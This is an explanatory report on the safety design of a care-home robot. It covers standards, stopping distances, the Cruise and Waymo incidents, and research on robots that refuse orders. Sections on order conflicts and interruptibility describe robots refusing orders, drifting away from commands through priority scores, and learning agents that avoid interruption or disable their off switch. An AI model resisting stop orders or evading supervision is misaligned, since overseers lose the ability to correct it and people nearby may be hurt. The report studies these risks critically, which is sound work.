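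Agility Robotics, an American company, has put such a layer on Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists a separate safety controller that meets performance level d. Under ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines these levels, a level d safety function averages less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or less than one in 114 years for a robot running day and night. A fleet of 1,000 could have almost nine a year, though each would hurt someone only if the robot needed the function at the time.

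The level describes how dependably the equipment works, not whether a correctly working detector will recognise a person lying on the floor under a blanket.

### What the standards require

Different standards cover different kinds of robot, and none was written for exactly this one.

| Standard | What it covers | Use for the care-home robot |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, 2025 edition | Industrial robots and the workplaces built around them | Methods for calculating distances and limiting contact forces |
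| ISO 13482, published in 2014 | Personal care robots, including mobile servants | The closest match |
| ISO 25785-1, in preparation | Industrial mobile robots that must balance actively | Relevant if the home buys a two-legged model |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for people and robots sharing a workspace. It describes two main ways to protect a person near a moving robot. Speed and separation monitoring keeps enough distance for the robot to stop before contact. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the force too low to injure. The force limits in ISO/TS 15066 are based on pain measurements in healthy adults, so they may not protect an 88-year-old with thin skin and brittle bones.

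ISO 13482 requires the maker of a personal care robot to assess its risks and reduce them through functions such as protective stops, speed limits and stability control. ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots more widely, so an assessor should check which edition the maker has used.

Machine standards also define three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 stops the machine under power and then cuts the power, and category 2 stops it and leaves the power on. A wheeled robot can usually use any of them, but a two-legged robot falls over if it loses power while standing.

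This is why Agility proposed a new standard for what it calls dynamically stable robots, as Automation World reports. Until ISO publishes one, the maker of a two-legged robot has to argue its own safety case from rules meant for machines that stay upright when switched off. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that key safety standards have lagged behind advances in the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standards.

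### How far away the robot has to stay

The method in ISO/TS 15066 adds up everything that can close the gap before the robot is at rest:

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed, usually assumed to be 1.6 metres a second if the robot doesn't measure it, and *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed. *T*ᵣ is the time the robot takes to react, *T*ₛ the time it takes to brake, and *B* its braking distance. *C* allows for a part of the body, such as an outstretched hand, being closer than the sensor has registered, and *Z* allows for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

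Suppose the care-home robot reacts in 0.2 seconds, and the allowances *C* and *Z* total 0.35 metres. When it is carrying nothing and moving at 0.8 metres a second, it can slow down by 1 metre a second every second, so it brakes for 0.8 seconds over 0.32 metres. While the robot reacts and brakes, the person can walk 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.8) = 1.6 metres. The robot also rolls 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 metres before it starts to brake. The total is 1.6 + 0.16 + 0.32 + 0.35 = 2.43 metres. With a full glass, the robot has to brake half as hard to avoid a spill.

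| Activity | Robot's speed | Braking time | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving empty | 0.8 m/s | 0.8 s | 2.43 m |
| Carrying a full glass | 0.8 m/s | 1.6 s | 4.03 m |
| Carrying a full glass slowly | 0.3 m/s | 0.6 s | 1.78 m |

Picking up the glass therefore adds 1.6 metres to the distance the robot needs. The safety layer has to apply the longer distance before the robot sets off with the glass, or use the longest distance for every activity. Most of the distance is what the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes. One more second between checks would add 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4 metres.

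The same calculation gives the extra distance a robot travels if it waits to rule out false alarms. If the detector wrongly reports a person once in every 100,000 checks, a robot that checks 100 times a second will stop unnecessarily about every 17 minutes, and staff will soon look for a way to switch the detector off. Requiring three detections in a row adds 0.02 seconds to the reaction time, during which the robot travels about 5 centimetres at full speed. This removes most random errors, but not repeated ones, such as when the detector mistakes a coat stand for a person in every image.

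Separation can't protect the resident whom the robot is escorting, because she walks within arm's reach. The robot has to protect her through low speed, rounded surfaces and limited force, while keeping its distance from everybody else. The safety layer needs a record of whom the robot is escorting, and her exemption from the separation rule must end when the escort ends. If the exemption carries over into the next activity, the robot may drive off at full speed while she is still beside it.

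### When stopping does harm

A stop is safe only if the robot can stay as it is without hurting anyone. An aerial robot must keep its motors running to stay in place. Molina and Santamaria give the example of a hover task that starts automatically whenever the robot is in the air and has no conflicting movement to make. A two-legged robot also needs its motors running to stand still. According to Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the emergency stop on an earlier Digit keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over.

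A gripper that needs power to stay closed drops its load when the power goes. If it is holding a cup of tea over someone's lap, a stop that cuts power may do more harm than the movement it prevented. If an arm has pinned a resident's hand against a table, locking the brakes keeps the hand trapped. The designer has to decide whether each joint should lock, go slack or back off slightly, and has to give staff a way to free a person by hand.

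Falling is the hardest of these hazards to remove. If a 65-kilogram robot has its centre of mass a metre above the floor, a fall releases about 640 joules. Sitting down halves both the height and the energy. It also makes the robot less likely to topple, but it takes time. If sitting takes two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 3.2 metres before the robot is down, so a robot that meets somebody two metres away at a corner can't finish in time. It may do better to stand still and keep its balance.

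Agility introduced its Digit 5 robot in September 2026. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the robot uses cameras and an Nvidia chip to watch continuously for people, and then avoids them, stops or sits down. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said that the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects. In the company's video, the robot sinks to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Earlier Digits at a car-parts factory couldn't detect people and worked behind a plexiglass barrier.

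Having several possible responses suits a balancing robot better than having only a stop, but the safety layer must then choose between them. It can choose wrongly, for example by making the robot step aside into a second person. It also depends on recognising people in camera images, which is harder to guarantee than a simple distance reading. The public evidence for Digit 5 is a press release, an interview and a promotional video, which show what Agility intends but not how often the robot responds correctly. An assessor should ask which response each kind of detection triggers, and what the robot does when the detector is unsure.

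### The Cruise car that moved again

Driverless cars also choose between activities, and investigators have examined one of their wrong choices in detail. On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was crossing an intersection in San Francisco. In the next lane, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the taxi's path, and the taxi hit her too. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using the external investigation that Cruise commissioned.

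| Seconds after the taxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and the software recorded a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi came to a stop |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spun because her body resisted the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connected and saw that the taxi was already pulling over |
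| 5.8 | The software registered the wheel slip and began to slow the taxi down |
| 8.8 | The taxi stopped for good, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

At 1.78 seconds the taxi could either stay where it was or pull over. Pulling over was meant to be the safe choice. The industry calls the result a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the minimum. After a light knock on the side, pulling over would have been reasonable, because other traffic can hit a car standing in a lane at night and the city had already complained that Cruise's cars got in the way of emergency crews.

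The taxi therefore made a choice that would have been sensible in a different situation. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. The engineering investigation found no hardware or software fault, so rating the equipment's performance level would not have revealed the problem. Koopman calls it a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system worked as built but was inadequate.

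Waiting would have had little downside. The taxi stood still for only a twentieth of a second, while the remote staff needed up to five seconds to connect. They could see and hear that something serious had happened. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their permission before it moved. If it had waited, they could probably have prevented the dragging, provided they had the authority to keep it stopped. Even according to the engineering report, an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking.

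The first impact was a separate failure. The woman entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. Braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but the taxi sent its braking command about half a second later.

The same rule would suit the care-home robot. After any contact, or if a wheel meets resistance that the robot can't explain, it should stay still and call someone. It should move again only if a member of staff releases it or its sensors show that the person is clear of it. Failing to detect a person is not enough, because the taxi's software had lost track of the woman. The robot could also stop on top of someone, as the taxi did when it came to rest with a tyre on at least one of her legs, so staff need a way to lift or roll it off a person without its motors.

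The robot should also keep recording after its first stop. The first clip the taxi sent to the remote staff lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator in January 2024, found that more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. The company let a full video "speak for itself" without pointing out the second movement, and connection problems probably kept officials at three of the meetings from seeing it clearly. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later. Cruise and General Motors commissioned the report, and the law firm interviewed no regulators, but these findings are unfavorable to the firm's clients.

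### The Waymo car and the traffic break

In November 2026, a driverless car run by the robotaxi company Waymo made a wrong choice in the same region, without touching anyone. The California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on a freeway, Interstate 280, so that a crew could clear debris. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, the car approached the stopped traffic and edged towards an opening near the patrol cars. The patrol told NBC Bay Area that several officers had manoeuvred their cars to block it. One patrol car swerved into the gap, and the Waymo then rejoined the queue. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, describes a faster attempt, in which the car tried to pass in the fast lane and then to get round the patrol car that had swerved.

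The car could either join the held traffic or carry on with its journey, and it tried to carry on. The footage can't show why. The software may not have recognised the slow, weaving patrol cars as a barrier, in which case it needs better recognition. Or it may have recognised them and still treated the gap as usable. In that case it needs a rule that removes an option before the car scores it, because a road that police have closed should never be an option.

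The California Department of Motor Vehicles cited this incident and another on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101. On 11 November it barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo had already recalled its software in May over construction zones, and had returned to freeways in the summer with an update. The department now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

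Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It also says the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The figures are compatible with the ban because nearly all of those miles were ordinary driving, and a car that is very safe on average can still handle a rare situation badly every time it meets one.

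California's rules also let emergency officials electronically order a company's autonomous cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A car going 65 mph travels more than two miles in that time, so the order helps with a fire or a long closure but comes too late for a car already approaching a patrol line.

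In a care home, a nurse might stand in a corridor with one arm out to keep people away from a wet floor. The robot needs 70 centimetres to pass and measures a gap of 90 centimetres beside her. A safety layer that checks distance and speed would slow the robot down but might still let it through. Staff therefore need a simple way to close a passage, such as a spoken command or a button on a tablet, and the chooser must then drop every route through it. If someone is deliberately blocking the way, the robot should wait and ask.

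### Telling people that the activity has changed

People near a robot plan their movements around what they think it is doing. A nurse holds out a glass because she expects the gripper to take it. A resident leans on the robot's handle because she expects the robot to keep walking beside her. If the robot has just switched to another task, the glass or the resident may fall. This can happen even when the robot's speed and force stay within every limit. The Cruise taxi created the same hazard, since anyone who ran to help would have expected the car to stay where it had stopped after hitting someone.

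People can miss a signal even when it is plainly visible. In the battery-failure experiments by Tessier and Dehais, most operators missed the ordinary signs that the robot had changed activity, but most gave up control when a message replaced the picture they were watching. Where a signal appears can therefore matter more than how many signals there are. For example, a resident looking at the floor in front of her feet will not see a coloured light on the robot's back.

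The people who read the message and still carried on had misjudged how much time they had left, so the robot should announce when it will change tasks and what the person should do. "I have to stop at this chair. Please sit down before I go" is more useful than "New task received".

How long the robot should wait after speaking depends on how closely the person's movements are tied to its own:

| Person's situation | What the robot does before it switches |
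|---|---|
| Leaning on the robot or holding its handle | Speaks, stops at a seat or rail, and waits until sensors in the handle show that she has let go |
| Passing an object to it or taking one from it | Completes the handover or withdraws slowly, and says which |
| Working beside it | Speaks, pauses for a moment, and then moves off slowly in the new direction |
| Walking past at a distance | Turns visibly before it speeds up |

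In the first row, the robot waits for evidence instead of a fixed five seconds, which would be too short for some residents. This still applies when a fall alarm sounds elsewhere. If the robot can't leave safely, it should pass the alarm to the staff at once and stay. But when the safety layer triggers a stop, the robot has to brake first and explain afterwards.

The announcement also has to match what the robot does. If the chooser announces a trip to the kitchen and the safety layer then holds the robot still, a nurse may step into the space she thinks it is about to leave. The software should announce a new activity only when the robot is free to start it, and correct the message if the safety layer intervenes. People may also assume they can walk right up to a seated robot, so the safety layer should keep it seated while anyone is within reach and make it warn them before it stands up.

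## When the robot's priorities conflict with an order

Suppose a nurse tells the care-home robot to wait beside the lift. In many designs, obeying people is one goal among several, each with a priority score. As the battery drains, the score for recharging rises. Once it passes the score for obeying, the robot drives off to its charger, although nobody programmed it to disobey. The nurse might have agreed to this if she had known about the battery. But she might have given the order because a colleague was about to push a bed out of the lift, and the scores don't take her reasons into account.

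### An experiment with a robot that refused orders

Schermerhorn and Scheutz built such a conflict into the planetary survey described earlier, in which the robot's transmission goals took priority over obeying orders late in each run. They wanted to find out whether this would help the team and whether people would accept it.

Ten students with no experience of robotics each searched a room for boxes and solved the multiplication problems inside, which stood in for measuring rocks. Meanwhile they gave spoken orders to a robot shown on a large screen. They believed it was real and in an identical room, but it was a simulation. A hidden assistant typed out their words so that the students wouldn't mistake a speech-recognition error for a refusal. Each student did three runs with a robot that only followed orders and three with one that could also act on its own priorities. The robot with its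 own priorities announced each change of goal and gave a reason when it refused an order.

| Average per student | Robot that only obeyed | Robot free to act |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions in three runs | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Commands given | 79.9 | 54.4 |
| Multiplications completed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Multiplications correct | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| "Helpful", from 1 to 9 | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| "Cooperative", from 1 to 9 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
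| "Appeared to disobey my commands", from 1 to 9 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The large gain in transmissions follows almost directly from the design, because the freer robot started transmitting by itself while the other waited for somebody busy with arithmetic. The drop in commands suggests the freer robot also needed less supervision. The students got more multiplications right, but with only ten people that difference could easily be chance.

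Nine of the ten students gave commands that the freer robot refused, yet the students rated the two robots equally disobedient. Schermerhorn and Scheutz conclude that people overlooked the refusals because they saw the benefit to the team. But the students gave a disobedience rating of 4.7 to a robot that never refused, so the disobedience question may have measured something else, such as how often the robot failed to understand an unusual phrase. The helpfulness ratings are better evidence that the students liked working with the freer robot.

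The experiment's main limitation is that the robot was always right. The deadline was real, only the robot could measure the signal, and its priorities matched the mission. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned a further experiment on "incompetent autonomy", in which the robot's decisions would harm the team's work. They also planned to repeat the original experiment with a physical robot, because they thought people might be much less tolerant of refusals from a machine in the same room.

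An experiment on a physical robot gives some reason for caution. *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robot* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) studied a design in which the robot's software and its human operator share control, and identified conflict over control between the two as one of two major challenges. Most operators in the battery-failure test described earlier had the same problem.

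### When a robot should refuse

A robot is sometimes clearly right to refuse an order, such as when a nurse at the far end of a corridor calls it over without seeing that a resident is leaning on its handle. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions an order should meet before a robot accepts it. The care-home examples here show how an order could fail each one.

| Condition | Example of an order that fails it |
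|---|---|
| The robot knows how to do it | Change a dressing, which nobody has taught it to do |
| It is physically able to do it | Move a wardrobe that is too heavy for its arm |
| It can do it now, given its other goals | Fetch a newspaper during an escort |
| The person has the standing to ask | Open the medicine cupboard for a visitor |
| Doing it would break no rule | Drive off while a resident is leaning on it |

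A low battery or an approaching deadline affects only the third condition. It often justifies a delay but rarely a flat refusal. If the robot says which condition has failed, the person can tell whether to wait, ask somebody else or correct a mistake.

Briggs and Scheutz wrote the last two conditions as a logical rule. The robot adopts an order as a goal if it has an obligation to the person who gave it and no principle permits it to leave the order undone. They demonstrated the rule with Nao, a small humanoid robot, at the edge of a raised surface. When a person told the robot to walk forward, its sonar detected no support ahead, so it refused and explained why. It refused a second time because walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot recorded the promise as an exception to its safety rule and walked forward when the person repeated the order.

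The explanation was useful because the person could learn from it what would change the robot's answer. But the robot accepted the promise without checking it. A visitor who says "I've got her, you can go" may not be strong enough to hold a resident, so the care-home robot should check its handle sensors or ask a member of staff. The demonstration was a proof of concept with a few short conversations, and Briggs and Scheutz had linked each failed check to its explanation by hand.

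IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* describes a safety rule that covers possible harm to anyone, including the robot. It points out that this swaps the second and third of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which in their original order require a robot to obey people even at a risk to itself. Refusing to walk off a table is sensible, because the person giving the order may not have noticed the edge. Refusing to block a runaway trolley would be a bad mistake if the trolley was rolling towards a resident. A rule that only sorts actions into safe and unsafe doesn't let the robot weigh damage to itself against injury to a person.

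In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues describe a care-home robot that follows a resident to her room because she asks for help, although it is supposed to stay available in the common area. They count this as a mistake about the robot's role. But if the robot only refuses, the resident still has no help, so it should pass her request to the staff and tell her it has done so.

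Briggs and colleagues also argue that a robot should refuse openly. If it pretends to accept an order and then does nothing, people form a false idea of how it works and may stop trusting it. Even a question can mislead people. If somebody tells the robot to take money from a resident's drawer and it asks which drawer, it sounds willing to do it. The researchers describe the evidence on this point as preliminary.

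Briggs and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which people told a Nao robot to knock over towers of soda cans, including a red one it had just built. The robot protested about the red tower and showed signs of distress if the person insisted. After three repeated requests, it knocked the tower down. Briggs and colleagues conclude from studies of this kind that a robot's objections can dissuade people. However, a persuasive protest is just as effective when the robot is wrong. Simulated distress would also be an unfair way to influence a confused resident, who may believe it is real.

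In *AI Rebel Agents*, Coman and Aha (2018) define a rebel agent as one that can oppose the goals or plans people give it, or the attitudes or behaviour of others. They argue that rebellion can serve ethics, safety and the correct execution of tasks, and they also assess its risks. Some of the agents they discuss could justify a rebellion with an alternative account of events, sincerely or deceptively. A care home should rule out deceptive accounts, because staff can't correct a refusal if the robot gives a false reason for it. In an earlier paper, *The AI Rebellion*, Aha and Coman also counted self-actualization among the benefits of protest and refusal, but that is no reason for a robot carrying water to refuse a nurse's order.

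### The off-switch game

A robot has reason to defer to people because they often know things that it doesn't, and because it may have misjudged what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to work out when these reasons are good enough to let a person decide. In the model, the robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, without giving the person a say. It can announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which counts as 0 points.

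Suppose the care-home robot is about to wake a resident for physiotherapy. Waking her is worth 10 points if the appointment still stands, which the robot estimates is 60% likely, and −10 points if the therapist has cancelled, which is 40% likely. Acting at once is therefore worth an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If the robot instead waits for a nurse who never makes mistakes, the nurse will let it wake the resident if the appointment stands and stop it if the therapist has cancelled. Being stopped is worth 0 points, so waiting is worth an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points.

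Waiting is better because the nurse's decision tells the robot something about whether the action is good. If she made the wrong decision with probability *e*, a good action would go ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*:

value of waiting = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

When the nurse's error rate *e* is 0.1, waiting is worth 5 points. Waiting is better than acting when *e* is below 0.4. At 0.5, the nurse's judgment is no better than chance, and waiting is worth only 1 point.

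The limit of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, a robot that would otherwise act should defer to anyone who is less likely to be wrong than it is. As the robot becomes more confident, fewer people meet that standard. The next table keeps the nurse's error rate at 10%.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Better choice |
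|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | Wait |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | Either |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | Act |
| 100% | 10 | 9 | Act |

A robot that is completely certain can learn nothing from the nurse, so it does worse by waiting if she ever makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is the best choice for such a robot only if the person is perfectly rational. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They consider it irresponsible to show the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child can't judge its driving.

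The robot bases this calculation on its own confidence, which may be misplaced. If it is 99% sure but right only 60% of the time, it acts at once and gains an average of 2 points, when waiting would have gained 5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra doubt makes it more willing to wait but less able to pick out a useful action, especially when it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't resolve conflicts with orders by making the robot doubt everything.

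### Objections to the game

The original model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. By its formula, someone who errs 10% of the time when 10 points are at stake errs about 45% of the time when 1 point is at stake, and about 1% of the time when 20 are. But a nurse may make more mistakes in an emergency, because she is frightened and has no time to think. The model also assumes that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic, and works out what the robot would do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. A designer still has to find out how often tired nurses and confused residents give mistaken orders.

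Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limitation of their game, which is that the robot can learn what the person wants only from whether she presses the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Suppose the appointment system is right 95% of the time. By the same formula, relying on it is worth 6 − 10 × 0.05 = 5.5 points, compared with 5 for relying on the nurse.

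*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a later version of the model in which the players have incomplete information, cites two further objections. The first, known as the problem of fully updated deference, extends the point about other sources. Once the robot has learned everything it can about what people want, its remaining uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to let them stop it. The second, from Ryan Carey, is that the robot's willingness to stop depends on a correct model of human preferences. If a programming error leaves the true preferences out of that model, the model may give the robot no reason to obey an order to stop.

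The arithmetic is still correct despite these objections, and it is a good guide to when the robot should ask before it acts. But if the robot obeys a stop order only when it calculates that stopping is better, an error in that calculation can make it ignore an order meant to protect people from the error.

### Learning without learning to avoid interruption

A robot that learns from experience can come to avoid interruptions without considering an order. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which earns it nothing. These interruptions lower the average reward for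 going outside to 0.5, less than for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers still want it to fetch the boxes.

Similarly, a care-home robot could learn to avoid the corridor where staff most often stop it. It could also learn to block the stop button if it had a way to do so.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions don't permanently distort what it learns. However often people have interrupted it, its own choices should approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether a robot meets this standard depends on its learning rule. Two common rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the action just taken towards a target:

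Q-learning target = reward + γ × estimate for the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + γ × estimate for the next action actually taken

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot's route passes the nurses' station, where staff stop it half the time. Carrying on from there is worth 10 points and stopping is worth 0. Ignoring γ, Q-learning values the route at 10, because it uses the better of the two actions even when the robot had to stop. Sarsa uses the action the robot took, including forced stops, so its estimate settles at about 5. If a longer route that avoids the station is worth 8, a robot using Q-learning will still learn to prefer the route past the station, while one using Sarsa will learn to avoid it.

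Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They repair Sarsa with a small change. When somebody interrupts the robot, the repaired version uses an action drawn from the robot's own way of choosing in its target, instead of the forced stop. In the example, its estimate for the route past the nurses' station returns to about 10 as the robot learns to choose the better action.

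The proof requires the robot to ignore some stop signals while it is learning, because a robot that always stops at a certain place can't learn what happens if it carries on. The share it ignores shrinks towards zero. Under one of the published schedules, at the highest setting allowed, the robot ignores 10% of signals in a place it has visited 100 times and 1% after 10,000 visits. No care home could accept this for a stop that protects people. The robot would have to do this learning in simulation, or obey every signal and give up part of the guarantee.

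The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also apply only if the robot faces a finite number of situations, can reach each one from any other, and keeps returning to all of them indefinitely. Orseau and Armstrong did not settle whether every kind of learning algorithm could be made safely interruptible.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether a learning rule ignores interruptions depends on the quantity it is meant to maximise. Researchers had suspected that it depended on whether the rule learns about the behaviour the robot is actually following, as Sarsa does, or about the best possible behaviour, as Q-learning does. But a version of Sarsa that learns about the robot's own intended behaviour also ignores interruptions.

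| Learning method | What it learns from | Does it adapt to interruptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | No |
| Sarsa, using intended actions | The next action the robot would have chosen | No |
| Sarsa, using actual actions | The next action, even if it was a forced stop | Yes, by avoiding situations that lead to them |
| Evolution strategies | Only the total reward from each attempt | Yes, in any way that raises the total |

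The methods in the last two rows can give a robot a reason to prevent people from stopping it. In Langlois and Everitt's simulations, agents trained with such methods disabled their off switch.

Ignoring interruptions has a disadvantage too. Langlois and Everitt show that a learner that ignores forced changes to its actions also fails to avoid damage that changes them. If driving over door sills gradually ruined its wheel motors, the robot could keep planning as if the wheels still worked. The designer therefore has to separate damage from interruptions in the training data, so that the robot learns from worn motors but not from a nurse's order to stop.

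Some interruptions are planned. If staff shut the robot down for maintenance at two every afternoon, it shouldn't begin a twenty-minute escort at five to two. Orseau and Armstrong note that the robot should prepare for such interruptions without resisting them, and that this may require a completely different solution.

A robot can pick up a similar bias without reinforcement learning. Suppose it records how long each corridor takes and plans the fastest route. If the records include the time it spent standing still after stop orders, the corridor past the nurses' station looks slow, and the planner begins to route the robot away from the people who supervise it. An assessor can check whether the software removes those stops from its travel times.

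### Declining to act and declining to stop

The robot in the 2009 experiment could decline both new tasks and requests to stop. One of its prepared replies began "Sorry, I cannot stop right now". That was harmless in a simulated survey, but a care home needs to treat the two kinds of refusal differently. If the robot declines a task, a person can usually find another way to get it done, but if it declines to stop, it continues a movement that somebody has tried to end, perhaps because the robot is about to hurt someone.

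Stopping unnecessarily also does much less harm than ignoring a necessary order to stop. Suppose people order the robot to stop 100 times. Ninety-nine of those orders are unnecessary, and each loses 3 points to delay. The other prevents a fall, which the designer counts as a loss of 1,000 points. Obeying all 100 orders loses 297 points to delay but avoids the 1,000-point loss.

The robot would do better if it could refuse only unnecessary orders, but it can't reliably identify them. People often order a stop because they have seen something the robot has missed, and the robot may then be very confident that the way is clear. The stop order should therefore go to the safety layer and never be weighed against the robot's goals.

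The robot also has to stay stopped, as it does after contact with a person. Otherwise, recharging or an urgent delivery may rank highest the next time it compares tasks, and it will start moving again. Anyone in the building should be able to stop the robot, but only staff should be able to release it. If a resident presses the button by accident, a nurse will have to walk a short way to release the robot, so it should tell staff at once where it is and what it was doing.

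The toddler's car is a harder case because stopping in moving traffic may be more dangerous than driving on. A care-home robot moves slowly indoors and can nearly always stop where it is. If stopping at once would be unsafe, for example when the robot is halfway through lowering a resident into a chair, it should finish that movement and drop the rest of the task.

| Order | What the care-home robot should do |
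|---|---|
| A nurse calls it away while a resident is leaning on it | Decline, say why, and offer to come once the resident is seated |
| A resident asks for help in her room while it is on duty in the lounge | Explain that it has to stay, and pass the request to staff |
| A nurse tells it to wait while its battery is low | Wait, and warn her how long the charge will last |
| Anyone tells it to stop | Stop first, and give any objection afterwards |
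| A visitor tells it to carry on after a stop | Stay where it is and call staff |
| A nurse says it is standing on someone's foot | Let her move it by hand, or move slowly only while she holds down a release button |

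## Testing whether the robot chooses correctly

The care-home robot now has a filter, a ranking, rules for switching and a safety layer. Even if each part works by itself, the robot may still choose badly because the parts affect each other. An assessor therefore has to test the whole robot's choices and know beforehand which ones are right.

### Writing down the right answers first

The robot's six activities allow 30 possible switches, and if each activity has three phases, there are 90 cases. For each case, the designer and the staff write down which activity the robot should choose and when it should switch.

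| Under way | Phase | New demand | Which should win | When to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escort | Resident leaning on the robot | Fall alarm | Escort, and the robot alerts staff at once | Not until she is seated |
| Escort | Resident resting in a chair | Fall alarm | Fall alarm | Immediately |
| Water | Carrying a full glass | Fall alarm | Fall alarm | After putting the glass on the nearest table |
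| Water | Driving to the kitchen | Newspaper | Water | After handing over the glass |
| Recharge | Battery at 5% | Water for a medicine | Recharge, and the robot tells the nurse | Once it has enough charge for the trip |

Staff should agree on these answers before they see the robot in action, or they may be tempted to accept whatever it does. Someone other than the programmer should lead this work, so that the answers don't just repeat the software's rules.

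A robot can also choose correctly for the wrong reason. A robot that leaves for every fall alarm will pass the test in which the resident is sitting in a chair. The assessor should therefore run tests in pairs that differ in one fact, such as whether the resident is sitting or leaning on the robot, and count a pair as passed only if the robot chooses correctly both times. A robot that always leaves would fail every such pair, even though it chooses correctly in half the runs.

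Other pairs should change a fact that ought to make no difference. For example, adding a newspaper request that can't rank first shouldn't change the robot's choice between the water and the walking stick.

### Scoring the choice, the timing and the recovery

Suppose the assessor runs 500 trials, with these invented results. Each column counts only trials that also passed the column before it.

| Situation | Trials | Right choice | Right moment to switch | Everything finished safely |
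|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no interruption | 400 | – | – | 396 |
| Two errands compete | 80 | 76 | 74 | 72 |
| Fall alarm during an escort | 20 | 18 | 11 | 8 |
| All | 500 | – | – | 476 (95%) |

The overall success rate is 95%, but the robot failed in 12 of the 20 alarm trials, which mattered most. The separate scores also show what to repair. The robot chose wrongly in only two of the alarm trials. Changing the priorities would not fix the other ten failures, in which the robot left at a dangerous moment (seven trials) or never went back for the resident (three trials).

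Twenty trials are also too few to show that a robot rarely fails. If it passes *n* trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that it mishandles fewer than one alarm in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure, and most of them will have to be run in simulation.

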